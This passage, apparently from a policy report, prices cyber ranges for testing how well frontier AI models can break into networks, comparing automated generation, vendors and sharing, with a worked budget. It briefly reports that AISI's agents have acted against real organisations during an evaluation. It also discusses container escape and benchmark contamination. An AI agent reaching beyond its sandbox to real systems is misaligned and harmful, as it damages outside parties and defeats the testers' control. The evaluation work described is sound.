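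| System | What software does | What people supply | How the result is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RangeFactory, by Jiang and colleagues | Learns which attacks can follow one another, composes chains, deploys them | Source collections, selection rules, reference networks, adapters | An agent completes the full attack; audit of a sample |
| ScenarioForge, by Acosta and colleagues | Turns a request into a network and an ordered set of challenges | The request and a stock of parts | Automatic checks of services, files, firewalls and some challenge steps |
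| Constraint-based synthesis, by Skandylas and Asplund | Arranges groups of machines, places credentials and objectives | Descriptions of each group, constraints, installation scripts | Solvable by design in simulation; virtual machines also need working exploits |
| ARCER, by Lupinacci and colleagues | Writes, corrects and deploys a configuration file | The scenario description and platform documentation | Syntax checker, then experts by hand |

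### The labour that remains

RangeFactory comes closest to removing expert work from each range. Nobody chose the vulnerabilities for a particular chain, deployed the chain or judged whether the attack had succeeded. People did choose the source collections, the rules for which environments qualified, the public network descriptions behind the layouts, and the sizes. Someone also had to create the fixed list of abilities that the software uses to match attacks, and the adapters, small programs that each confirm a particular kind of effect. A vulnerability with an unfamiliar effect needs a new adapter. Jiang and colleagues did not record the hours spent creating the list and adapters or choosing the network descriptions.

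Generated chains would probably still be cheap if the missing preparation hours were counted. If all the preparation had cost £500,000, about as much as the earlier estimate for Zero Energy, it would come to about £1,740 for each of the 287 chains. The preparation would have to cost £143.5 million (287 × £500,000) before a generated chain became as expensive as one hand-built range.

That comparison overstates the case for automation. It applies only to a tester who wants hundreds of ranges, because the first one costs as much as the whole system. It also equates a chain of three known vulnerabilities with a hardened company network, though nobody has shown that the two measure the same ability.

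RangeFactory and ScenarioForge also got some of their vulnerable software from Vulhub, whose contributors had already packaged it. Acosta and colleagues had 294 Vulhub images available. This saves a lot of work for a builder whose threat model fits this kind of software, but one who needs something else has to make the parts first.

Cheap construction also shifts costs to testing. Kimi-K3's median run on RangeFactory's ranges lasted 44.6 minutes when it was told which services to target. At that length, running one model once on all 1,148 ranges would take about 850 hours, compared with 497 hours for the first attempts during construction. A tester could use fewer ranges, but would then spread the preparation cost over fewer of them.

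### Windows networks

Jiang and colleagues build only linear chains of known vulnerabilities in Linux containers. They don't claim to cover Windows domains, cloud permission systems, or attacks that branch and rejoin. ScenarioForge can build longer chains, with up to ten objectives, but its vulnerable services also run in containers. CyRIS can run Windows, and Skandylas and Asplund build virtual machines, which don't rule it out. None of the four projects reports building an Active Directory domain, whereas AISI's hardest range had three separate Active Directory forests.

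Coding agents may already be reducing the work of building a range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write CyRIS files from 28 pages of documentation, so a current model can probably write configuration files for Ludus, the tool in Elastic's guide that deploys virtual machines. It could also write the scripts that create accounts and set permissions. A strong model could then test the range by attacking it, as in RangeFactory's validation. But there seems to be no published measurement of how much time this saves on a Windows network.

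Composition is also likely to be harder in Active Directory. RangeFactory can test its parts separately because each vulnerability belongs to a single piece of software. Many Active Directory weaknesses come from relationships, such as a help-desk account that can reset an administrator's password. That weakness exists only after someone has created both accounts and set their permissions, so a builder can't package it as a self-contained part the way Vulhub packages a vulnerable web server. Software could still generate the relationships and test them by attack, but it would have to run those tests on the assembled network, where each attempt takes longer and a failure is harder to trace.

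## The case for buying or sharing ranges

Software can now cheaply generate chains of Linux weaknesses, but a hardened Windows network still seems to take specialists months to build. People who favour buying or sharing ranges accept that cost and try to spread it across more users. If ten testers shared a range that cost £500,000 to build, each would pay £50,000.

The gain from sharing a range depends on what the extra users test. If ten organisations run the same model on the same range, each pays a tenth of the cost, but together they have results for only one model. The nine repeats help check the first result, but testing nine other models would probably be more useful.

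### What vendors offer

SpecterOps, the firm that helped build Zero Energy, sells the product closest to an end-to-end assessment. It advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom scenarios, managed hosting with a contractual standard of service, and expert help interpreting results. According to its datasheet, the scenarios come from attacks its consultants have carried out in clients' networks, and each scenario has a known path to completion.

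SpecterOps also offers to compare models with human completion rates. This could save the buyer the cost of a human trial, but the firm's advertising omits the rates, the number of people they are based on and the size of each scenario. If the 24 scenarios had each cost £500,000, the catalogue would have cost £12 million, so most of the scenarios are probably smaller than Zero Energy or reuse one another's parts.

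Hack The Box launched its AI Range on 3 December 2025. In the launch release, Ophie (2025) called it the world's first controlled cyber range for testing AI security agents. AISI was already building such ranges in February 2025, so the claim could be true only of products on sale. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* describes thousands of continuously updated targets. In the company blog post *Benchmarking AI security*, b3rt0ll0 (2025) promised new targets every week, a log of everything the agent does, and a leaderboard.

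A target is not necessarily a multi-host range, though. The benchmark b3rt0ll0 described covers the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common security weaknesses in web applications, which a tester can measure on single machines. Help Net Security reports that in a contest Hack The Box ran in April 2025, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams, but did far worse than people on the final multi-step challenges. Those models are long out of date, but the contest shows that thousands of simple targets could miss a weakness that a few ranges would reveal.

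Cloud Range's AI Validation Range, which went on sale in 2026, mainly tests how well an AI defends a network. Help Net Security reports that it includes a library of automated attacks, alongside the licensed tools and simulated traffic. The AI responds to these attacks as part of a security operations centre, the team that watches a network and responds to intrusions. A buyer would have to adapt the product to test whether a model can break in.

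| Offer | What the seller says it includes | Main role of the AI | Public price for AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps | Ready-made or custom ranges, managed hosting, help with interpretation | Attacker | None |
| Hack The Box AI Range | Thousands of targets, weekly additions, activity logs, leaderboard | Attacker or defender | None |
| Cloud Range AI Validation Range | Licensed tools, simulated traffic, automated attacks | Defender | None |

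None of the three advertises model usage as included, so the buyer presumably pays for it separately. The buyer also has to connect its agent to the vendor's network, choose scenarios that match its threat model, and decide what a score means for releasing or restricting a model. A vendor that hosts the range may be able to see what a model does there, which is a problem for testers with early access to an unreleased model.

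### What a subscription might cost

Hack The Box's *Pricing & Plans* page listed its entry plan for training people at $250 per seat per month, and G2's *HTB Enterprise Platform Pricing Overview* still showed that price in April 2026. Larger plans require a quotation. The seat price is a poor guide to AI testing because a person usually attacks one network at a time, while a tester may want to run dozens of copies of an agent at once. The £590,500 that Hack The Box received for its infrastructure ranges is probably a better guide to the price of custom work.

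The most useful public figure is $500,000 a year for a product from SimSpace, another company that sells ranges for training security staff. It comes from Forrester (2025), a consultancy that SimSpace paid to study the product's value. Forrester interviewed five people whose organisations used the product, then modelled a hypothetical bank with 20,000 employees, 150 of them in security. SimSpace supplied the fee for this bank. Actual fees varied widely with the number of simultaneous users and virtual machines.

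Even with the subscription, Forrester assumed that two analysts would each spend a quarter of their time maintaining the range and planning exercises, at a cost of about $55,000 a year. It also included $90,000 for travel to exercises, which an AI tester wouldn't need. Without travel, the bank's bill comes to about $555,000 a year, or $46,000 a month.

SimSpace also wants to sell to AI testers, and its *How Cyber Ranges Are Evolving Into AI Proving Grounds* argues that training ranges already solve the problem of testing AI without risking live systems. Suppose building a range costs $650,000 (about £500,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound) and maintaining it costs $5,000 a month. If the range lasts ten months, owning it costs $70,000 a month. Renting at the price Forrester's bank paid would be about a third cheaper, and owning would become cheaper only if the range lasted longer than about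 16 months.

The comparison holds only if the rented range measures what the tester needs, and nobody has shown that SimSpace's product does. Under a subscription, the vendor bears the risk that models will soon solve the range, provided that it keeps replacing old material, but the buyer may not use the range enough to justify the price. At $46,000 a month, a tester that assesses four models a month pays about $11,600 for each, excluding model usage costs, while one that needs a single assessment may still have to pay for a year.

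### Sharing tools, ranges and facilities

Teams can start by sharing the software around a range. AISI released Inspect, its evaluation framework, in 2024, and a toolkit for running agents in its sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach, in 2025. In June 2026 it published its Engineering Playbook, which explains how to contain agents, manage and audit calls to model providers, and run evaluations at scale. AISI says teams usually develop this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it.

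Some organisations have already saved work this way. AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect because Inspect offered features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, another independent evaluator, built its cloud platform on Inspect. But these tools don't supply a corporate network to attack. Ghanem said in 2025 that Inspect's off-the-shelf setups were mostly flat networks of containers, so a tester who adopted them still had to find or build a multi-host range.

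*AgentCyberRange* is a benchmark from Fudan University with eight multi-host ranges containing 156 internal machines. Anyone can download the ranges, along with software that deploys them, resets them between runs and verifies results. Some ranges include antivirus software or honeypots (decoy machines that reveal an intruder). A new user pays for servers, model usage and some setup time, but not for designing the ranges. *AgentCyberRange* argues that the shortage of open ranges makes it harder to spot dangerous capabilities early. It lists AISI's The Last Ones as closed, so outsiders have to trust AISI's account of what that range tests.

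Governments also share physical facilities. *Cyber Range Infrastructure Limitations and Needs of Tomorrow*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper by Urias, Stout and colleagues, describes the "multi-million dollar ranges" that US defence bodies have built. Its main example is the National Cyber Range, which the Department of Defense owns. Defence projects used it once in fiscal year 2011, eight times in 2013 and 58 times in 2016. At an assumed running cost of $10 million a year, each use would have cost $1.25 million in 2013 and about $172,000 in 2016.

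Sharing a facility also creates work. Urias and colleagues describe exercises in which several organisations each supplied part of a network. Some didn't hand over the passwords needed to repair their part. Others changed settings without recording them, so engineers had to reload machines several times. One device's licence had to be activated online, but the range had no internet connection. A single owner can make these mistakes too, but they are more likely when nobody controls the whole network.

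Two US energy facilities show how AI testers might get access to publicly provided ranges, though both focus on attacks against AI systems. The US Department of Energy describes the Mjölnir AI Testbed as a platform where utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors and AI companies can measure how easily an attacker can manipulate a model. NLR, a US national laboratory for energy research, offers isolated tests of attacks on AI models in its ARIES Cyber Range. Neither facility is described as testing whether a model can carry out an intrusion.

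### Why sharing conflicts with secrecy

A range measures a model's skill only if the model has to work out the attack. Once a range is public, people can publish solutions, which can end up in a model's training data. Ghanem said this had effectively happened with public capture-the-flag tasks, whose players like to publish their solutions. A model that has read a solution may succeed by recalling it, and the tester may not be able to tell.

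Developers can also deliberately train their models on a range. b3rt0ll0 wrote that AI agents have "never been trained" on Hack The Box's new scenarios, but the same post advertises the AI Range as a place to improve agents through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Both claims can be true when a scenario is new, but the first becomes less reliable as more customers train on it. SpecterOps sells to both AI companies and the governments that test their models, so a government buyer would need to know whether a company had already trained its models on the same scenarios.

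Even a private range exposes some of its contents when a tester uses a model hosted by its developer, because the output of every command the agent runs goes to the developer's servers. An agreement can limit what the developer keeps or trains on, but each additional tester needs such an agreement too.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before, so it built an internal version from 20 more recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, so leaked answers probably weren't the only reason for the gap between the two models. OpenAI had to build a second benchmark to learn that, and replacing a whole corporate network would have cost far more.

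Sharing a range can save money even if leaks greatly shorten its useful life. If ten testers use a range equally, its useful life can fall to a tenth before the build cost per assessment is as high as it would be for one private owner. But a leak can also make a weak model look dangerous, and a tester who knows about the leak may dismiss a good score from a model that is dangerous.

Some kinds of sharing avoid most of this problem. Inspect contains no secret attack path, so publishing it reveals little. The National Cyber Range keeps hardware in a common pool and wipes it after each event, so projects at different classification levels can use the same equipment without revealing their scenarios to one another. A small group of governments could also share ranges without publishing them. AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, have already assessed the cyber capabilities of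 Kimi K3 together.

As another compromise, a builder could publish a range generator and keep each new range private, so that others could check the method without seeing the test. But the generator's parts would be public. A model could learn RangeFactory's 239 parts and still not know how a particular range combined them, so the test would measure planning better than vulnerability discovery.

### Whether a suitable range is now on sale

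Ghanem said in February 2025 that the available ranges weren't right for AISI, before Hack The Box launched its AI Range and Cloud Range launched its product. His complaint may therefore be out of date, particularly for a company that wants to check that a security agent does its job safely before using it. AISI instead needs to know how much damage a frontier model could do without its safeguards. For that purpose, SpecterOps is the only one of the three vendors that advertises long attacks across enterprise networks as its main product.

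AISI's own purchases are weaker evidence for ready-made ranges than they first appear. The thanks on SpecterOps' page are for ranges built for AISI's research, not for the catalogue. AISI also helped build Zero Energy, which differed from SpecterOps' standard offer because it had no known path to completion. AISI has bought expertise while keeping control over what to test, though this brings some dependence on its suppliers.

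The catalogue may also be out of date. SpecterOps still advertises long-term reasoning and complex attack chains as areas where current models struggle, but the Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that Zero Energy was solved the first time the institute used it. Before paying for a scenario, a buyer who wants to distinguish between the strongest models should therefore ask which recent models have failed it.

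Zero Energy might be a good range to share. At the estimated £500,000, it cost an average of about £167,000 for each of the three models tested, before model usage. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI plans to test other companies' models, which would lower the average. Two models have now solved Zero Energy, so AISI would lose less by sharing it with other institutes than it would have before the Astra tests. The main risk is that sharing it would give away parts of later ranges, if AISI reuses some of its accounts, configurations or defences.

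## What licences, servers and model usage cost, with a worked budget

How much a tester saves by replacing expert labour depends on what licences, servers and model usage add to the bill.

AISI has reported what models cost to run in its ranges. Ghanem explained why the institute chose physical servers but gave no prices. The prices below for licences, security software and hosting are therefore assumptions, set close to public list prices from 2024 and 2025. Anyone planning a range should replace them with current quotations.

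### Windows licences

Microsoft licenses Windows Server by the processor core. A buyer has to license every physical core in the server, with a minimum of 16, even if the virtual machines on it use only a few. The licence bill therefore depends heavily on how many cores the server has.

The Standard and Datacenter editions of Windows Server differ mainly in how many virtual machines they allow. Licensing all of a server's cores with Standard allows two virtual machines on that server to run Windows Server, and each additional two require licensing all the cores again. Datacenter allows any number.

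When Microsoft released Windows Server 2025 in late 2024, the list price for 16 cores was roughly $1,200 for Standard and $6,800 for Datacenter. At those prices, licensing every core of a 64-core server once costs about $4,800 for Standard or $27,200 for Datacenter.

| Windows virtual machines on the server | Standard | Datacenter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4,800 | $27,200 |
| 10 | $24,000 | $27,200 |
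| 12 | $28,800 | $27,200 |
| 25 | $62,400 | $27,200 |
| 75 | $182,400 | $27,200 |

Datacenter is cheaper above ten virtual machines on a server of any size, because both prices rise with the number of cores. A 25-machine range is well past that point. With Datacenter, running more copies of the network on the same server adds nothing to the licence cost.

Staff workstations normally run Windows 11, which Microsoft licenses separately, by user or device. A builder can avoid these licences by running Windows Server on every machine and setting some up to look like workstations, though this makes the range slightly less realistic. Microsoft also requires access licences for the users or devices that connect to a Windows server. These would probably add about $1,000 for a range with no real staff.

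Microsoft also offers free evaluation copies, which last 180 days for Windows Server and 90 days for the business edition of Windows 11. Five months of building would use about 150 of the 180 days. An expired copy of Windows Server shuts itself down every hour, which would ruin a 15-hour run. Restoring a saved copy of the network doesn't solve this, because the evaluation still expires on the same date. Engineers would have to rebuild the machines from new evaluation copies about twice a year. If each rebuild took one person a week, each would cost about $2,100 at the salary used in the budget below, far less than Datacenter licences.

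The licence terms may be a bigger obstacle than the labour. Microsoft offers evaluation copies so that customers can try out Windows, which is different from using them for a year to measure AI models. A public body would probably want written permission.

Microsoft licenses Visual Studio subscriptions, its package for programmers, per person instead of per computer. A subscriber may install Windows Server on any number of machines to develop and test software. The Professional level cost about $1,200 per person for the first year in 2025, so subscriptions for four builders would cost about $4,800. However, everyone who uses the test machines needs a subscription, and it isn't clear that the terms cover an AI agent attacking Windows, since Microsoft wrote them for people testing their own programs.

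Microsoft limits the use of purchased Windows Server licences on computers rented from some large cloud companies, including Amazon and Google. A builder may have to rent from a smaller hosting firm or pay the cloud company for Windows by the hour.

The budget uses the full Datacenter price, which is likely the most that licences would cost on one server. This makes labour less likely to come out as the largest cost.

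### Endpoint protection

Windows includes basic antivirus software at no extra charge. Vendors usually charge a monthly fee per machine for products that record activity on each machine and report it to a central console. The budget assumes $15 per machine per month, close to Microsoft's 2025 price for the fuller of its two server protection plans. At that rate, monitoring would cost $375 a month for a 25-machine network and $1,125 a month for three copies of the network.

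The fee is modest, but many of these products depend on the vendor's cloud service. Mathur reports that AISI ran all its Zero Energy evaluations with the internet off. A builder who wants similar isolation has to find a product that works offline, or allow a limited connection to the vendor and make sure the agent can't use it to get out. At the same salary, three weeks of an engineer's time on this would cost more than a year's subscription for one copy of the network.

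### Why AISI uses virtual machines on physical servers

Ghanem's team considered running containers under Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many computers, with a tool such as Cilium to control which containers could communicate. They rejected this option because Windows and realistic monitoring would still have been difficult.

Virtual machines on physical servers gave the team close control over the network. They also let it run unpatched commercial software fairly safely, which matters because a range is supposed to contain software with known flaws. The team was exploring Proxmox, an open-source platform for running virtual machines, and Vagrant, a tool that creates them from a script. Proxmox has no compulsory licence fee, so the hypervisor need not add to the bill. The main expenses are hardware, Windows licences and the time of people who know how to set up the range.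 AISI's nested arrangement also reduced realism, since it was the reason Zero Energy ran without Credential Guard.

Containers are much cheaper when the threat model allows them. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* has ten ranges that run in Docker containers, with some contents taken from public collections such as VulnHub and Docker Hub. Running the ranges requires no Windows licence. But the ten ranges contain only 14 challenges, so at least six have a single challenge each. These are closer to capture-the-flag tasks than to The Last Ones.

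Containers share the host's kernel, so an agent that finds a flaw in the kernel might escape from any of them. A careful tester would run the whole container range inside a virtual machine. This need not add much to the price, because an ordinary rented cloud computer is already a virtual machine.

### Servers for one copy of the network

A case study on Superuser, a site about the open-source cloud software OpenStack, gives a rough idea of the hardware. To train people, an organisation called CK built a range on physical servers with 64 cores, 512 GB of memory and 4 TB of storage. In tests, 50 simultaneous users kept the processors about 70% busy.

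CK's scenarios are small, each with two to five virtual machines and 6 to 16 GB of memory in total. At around 3 GB per machine, a 25-machine network would need about 80 GB. A Windows network with domain controllers (the servers that hold Active Directory accounts) and endpoint protection would need more, so the budget assumes 6 GB per machine, or 150 GB per copy. A 512 GB server could then hold three copies, with about 60 GB left for the hypervisor. Storage is less of a constraint. CK's disk images are 10 to 15 GB each, so three copies of a 25-machine network would need at most about 1.1 TB.

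Superuser also claims that CK cut its costs by 60%, but gives neither the original bill nor the new one. The site promotes the software that CK used, so the case study is more useful as a guide to hardware than to savings.

In 2025 AWS charged about $6 an hour for a physical server with 64 cores and 512 GB of memory, rented on demand in its Virginia region. If the server ran three copies of the Windows range, each copy would cost about $2 an hour. A Linux range of 25 containers, each using about 1 GB, would fit on an ordinary 32 GB cloud machine, which cost about $0.40 an hour, or about a fifth of the price of hosting one copy of the Windows range.

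Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median length on Zero Energy take 185 hours. Hosting them would cost about $370 on the Windows servers and $74 on the container hosts. The $296 difference is less than the cost of model usage for two median runs.

Servers cost more while people are building the range, because engineers tend to leave them on. A physical server at $6 an hour, running day and night for five months, costs about $21,900, compared with $1,460 for the container host. Over a full year the physical server would cost nearly $53,000, so a builder who needs one for that long should probably buy it or negotiate a monthly price.

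### Copies for parallel runs

One copy of the network is enough if the tester has time to do the runs one after another, but a deadline can require more copies. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the model's median run was short enough that two copies could just about finish 12 runs in those four days, with almost no time left to reset the network or repeat a failed run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security, so each copy could finish only two runs in four days, and 12 runs would need six copies. With two weeks, two copies would be enough.

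If the tester pays by the hour, the number of copies hardly affects the rent, since six copies for four days cost about the same as two copies for 12 days. But six copies of the Windows range need two servers, and the second server needs its own Datacenter licence at $27,200, more than five times the roughly $5,100 in model usage for GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. A Linux range avoids this extra cost, because the tester can rent six container hosts for four days and then give them back.

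Containers save the most money for testers with short deadlines and slow models. AISI has only short access to unreleased models, so its preference for Windows machines costs it more than the same preference would cost a company testing its own product.

### Model usage per run

AISI's 2026 reports give several prices. These are for different tests and models, so they show a range of costs rather than a trend.

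| Test | Tokens per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Single cyber tasks, several models | Up to 50 million | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Multi-host range, Anthropic's Opus models | 100 million | About $85 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run | Not published | About $50 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, median run | 73.1 million | $168 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra, median run | Not published | $429 |

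The $85 figure comes from AISI's July report on open-weight models, as quoted in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a blog post on how much attackers and defenders spend on tokens. The post corrects a much higher estimate that circulated after AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. A commentator named Breunig had multiplied the 100-million-token budget by $125 per million tokens to get $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for ten.

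Breunig's $12,500 is a ceiling, as the post says, because it prices all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, Anthropic's list price for output, the text that the model writes. Input, the text that the model reads, cost $25 per million. An agent sends the model its earlier commands and their results again at nearly every step, so most of the tokens in a long run are input, and much of that input is repeated. Providers usually charge far less for repeated input. If Anthropic charged a tenth of its input price for all 100 million tokens, they would cost $250. The real bill for Mythos Preview was probably much nearer $250 than $12,500.

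The Opus models cost $85 for 100 million tokens, or $0.85 per million. For GPT-6.2 Astra at Zero Energy, dividing the median cost by the median token count gives about $2.30 per million. Both are far below the list price for output, so a budget based on list prices can easily be too high by a factor of ten or more.

In the Zero Energy figures, the fastest run cost about $9 an hour, GPT-6.2 Astra's median was about $11, and GPT-6 Astra's was about $10. If later models use tokens at a similar rate, a tester can estimate the model bill at roughly $10 for each hour a run is expected to last, which is more than the assumed rent for an entire physical server.

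Repeated runs increase the cost, though slowly. The earlier total of about $2,000 for 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs is only approximate, because a few long runs can raise the average well above the median. The published medians also cover only successful runs, so they exclude the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs. A weak model can cost more to test than a strong one, since it may keep running until its budget runs out.

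AISI's earlier work on The Last Ones used more tokens. The run counts it published in April cover nine models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, and imply at most 5.75 billion tokens. That would cost about $4,900 at the Opus rate. Some of the models cost more than Opus and others less, but even at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate the total would be about $13,000.

A tester can cut this bill by giving each agent fewer tokens, but the saving is usually too small to justify the loss of information. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its single cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. At the Opus rate, an attempt costs about $2 with 2.5 million tokens and about $42 with 50 million, but a tester who stopped at 2.5 million would wrongly conclude that the models couldn't do those tasks.

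The low budget can also hide how fast models are improving. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes an AISI analysis of time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. The trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. AISI says it uses the lower limit in that work because models otherwise succeed so often that their time horizons become impossible to calculate. The low limit is then a way of coping with a shortage of harder tasks, which are expensive to make.

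AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 50 to 100 million tokens adds five points, the next five take another 100 million tokens and the five after that take 200 million more. AISI concluded that accurate evaluation would become increasingly expensive on hard tasks, but that the cost per run need not become unmanageable.

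### The assumptions in the worked budget

The budget covers a Windows range of 25 virtual machines and a Linux range of 25 containers. Each is slightly larger than The Last Ones, which has around 20 hosts in four subnets, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The five-month build time is AISI's figure for Zero Energy.

The salary comes from Forrester's study of SimSpace's training range, which put half a year of analyst time at about $55,000. That is about $110,000 a year, $9,170 a month or $53 an hour. This probably understates what range builders cost, because Forrester priced staff who maintain a range and plan exercises, and people who can design a hardened network are likely to earn more.

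The budget also assumes that one paid supervisor watches three runs at a time, because AISI's agents have acted against real organisations during an evaluation. Supervision adds about $17.70 per hour to each run. It is the main reason the hourly cost here is much higher than the $4 in the report's first worked example, which covered only hosting.

| Item | Windows range | Linux range |
|---|---|---|
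| Labour | $9,170 per person per month for five months | Same |
| Windows licences | $27,200 for one 64-core server | None |
| Endpoint protection | $16,875 for three copies over 15 months | None |
| Server during the build | $21,900 | $1,460 |
| Upkeep | $5,000 a month | Same |
| Use | Ten models over ten months | Same |
| Runs | 12 per model, 15.4 hours each | Same |
| Server per hour of each run | $2.00 | $0.40 |
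| Supervision per hour of each run | $17.70 | Same |
| Model usage per run | $168 | Same |

The upkeep, useful life and number of models are the same as in the first worked example. The 15 months of endpoint protection cover five months of building and ten months of use. The budget leaves out the human trial. At the same salary, 100 hours of testers' time would add $5,300.

### What the budget shows

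Building the Windows range with a team of four costs $183,300 in labour. Licences, endpoint protection and the server used during the build bring the build cost (F in the formula) to about $249,300. Adding ten months of upkeep and dividing by ten models gives a fixed cost of $29,930 per assessment. The 12 runs in each assessment cost another $5,650, bringing the total to about $35,600 per assessment.

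| Team | Build labour | Windows range, per assessment | Labour's share | Linux range, per assessment | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | $91,700 | $26,400 | 35% | $19,700 | 47% |
| 4 people | $183,300 | $35,600 | 52% | $28,800 | 64% |
| 8 people | $366,700 | $53,900 | 68% | $47,200 | 78% |

Build labour is the largest cost in all six cases. For a team of two, it is less than half the total but still far larger than any other cost. The other costs for the four-person Windows range are as follows.

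| Item | Cost per assessment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Build labour | $18,330 | 52% |
| Upkeep | $5,000 | 14% |
| Windows licences and endpoint protection | $4,410 | 12% |
| Supervision | $3,260 | 9% |
| Server during the build | $2,190 | 6% |
| Model usage | $2,020 | 6% |
| Server during runs | $370 | 1% |

Model usage attracts the most attention but is one of the smallest items in the budget. If upkeep is mostly staff time, people account for about three quarters of the total. Most published run costs leave out much of the cost of supervision. The $168 median for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, excludes supervision.

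A higher day rate would increase labour's share of the cost. At £1,000 a day, the rate assumed earlier for contractors, four people working for five months would cost about $520,000. Each Windows assessment would then cost about $69,000, of which 75% would be build labour. Labour's share would also rise if evaluation copies or developer subscriptions replaced Datacenter licences.

The Linux range saves about $6,700 per assessment on licences and servers, whatever the size of the team. Over the range's life that comes to $67,000, or the cost of about seven person-months of labour. These figures leave out any difference in build time, and the Linux range is probably quicker to build. Containers start quickly, and a builder can take many of them from public collections, whereas Active Directory has to be configured for the particular network. If containers cut a four-person build from five months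 to three, they would save about $73,000 in labour, slightly more than the savings on licences and servers.

The advocates of hand-built ranges are right about where the money goes. This doesn't show that the money is well spent, and it explains why their opponents are so interested in automating design, which would save more than any other change.

### What would reverse the result

Testing more models is the simplest way to make running costs exceed build labour. For the four-person Windows range, this happens at 33 models. Model usage alone costs more than build labour at 91 models, or at 36 if each run costs as much as GPT-6 Astra's median run. A single institute would struggle to assess that many models before the range went out of date, but several institutes sharing a range could.

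Testing each model more thoroughly has a similar effect. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Claude Mythos Preview. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is better. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. Measuring a true rate of 30% to within ten percentage points would take about 81 runs.

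At $168 a run, 81 runs would cost about $13,600 in model usage. Supervision would cost $22,000, because someone would have to watch three runs at a time for 416 hours, and the server would add $2,500. The total is about $38,000 per model. Testing ten models would cost more than twice as much as the four-person team's build labour and slightly more than the eight-person team's. Few testers need the precision of 81 runs, because a model that breaks into a hardened network even three times out of ten is already a serious concern, but someone comparing two versions of a safeguard might.

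Higher prices per run could also make model usage the main cost. With ten models and 12 runs each, model usage would equal the four-person team's labour if a run cost about $1,530, nine times the GPT-6.2 Astra median. If a run had really cost Breunig's $12,500, model usage would have come to $1.5 million, over four times everything else in the budget, and cheaper ranges would have done little to reduce the total.

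A run on a harder range could cost $1,530. At the Opus rate, that buys about 1.8 billion tokens, 18 times the budget AISI used for The Last Ones. Success on AISI's tasks rises by the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, so a tester trying to find the limits of a strong model might spend that much. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks bigger budgets could improve on the Zero Energy results.

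Human defenders would raise running costs. Zero Energy had nobody responding to the intruder. If a tester added one analyst to each run, at $53 an hour, 12 runs of 15.4 hours would cost about $9,800, nearly five times as much as the model usage. Over ten models the analysts would cost $98,000, more than the build labour of a two-person team. The real cost would probably be higher, because the analysts would have to work through the night and a single analyst is a poor substitute for a security operations centre. An AI defender would cost much less, perhaps as little as the attacking agent.

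The last way to reverse the result is to build the range faster. If two people assembled the Linux range from existing parts in one month, the labour would cost $18,300. Each assessment would then cost about $12,200, with 15% going to build labour, 44% to running costs and 41% to upkeep. Spending less on design would save very little, and the tester would do better to automate supervision or reduce the monthly upkeep work.

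## How long a range stays useful and what upkeep it needs

The worked budget assumed that a range lasts ten months and needs $5,000 of upkeep a month, but both figures were guesses. AISI's published results for three ranges suggest that ten months is optimistic for a tester working with the strongest models.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two published ranges were The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, which has seven steps. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run machinery in a factory or power plant, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both ranges, the agent starts with a foothold in the network, and nobody defends the network.

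AISI tested seven models on the two ranges. When it published its summary, which its blog lists between posts dated 19 February and 23 March 2026, no model had finished either range. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to do so, solving The Last Ones three times in results published in April. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI learned little about whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

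By May, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had solved both ranges, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The Decoder had reported that GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, but AISI's May post gave three without mentioning the earlier figure.

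| Model | Published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | No solves, 16 steps on average | No solves |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10, 22 steps on average | No solves |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The Last Ones therefore went unsolved for at most two months after AISI first published results on it, and Cooling Tower for about three. AISI had the ranges for longer, but the dates of its posts don't show when it began using them.

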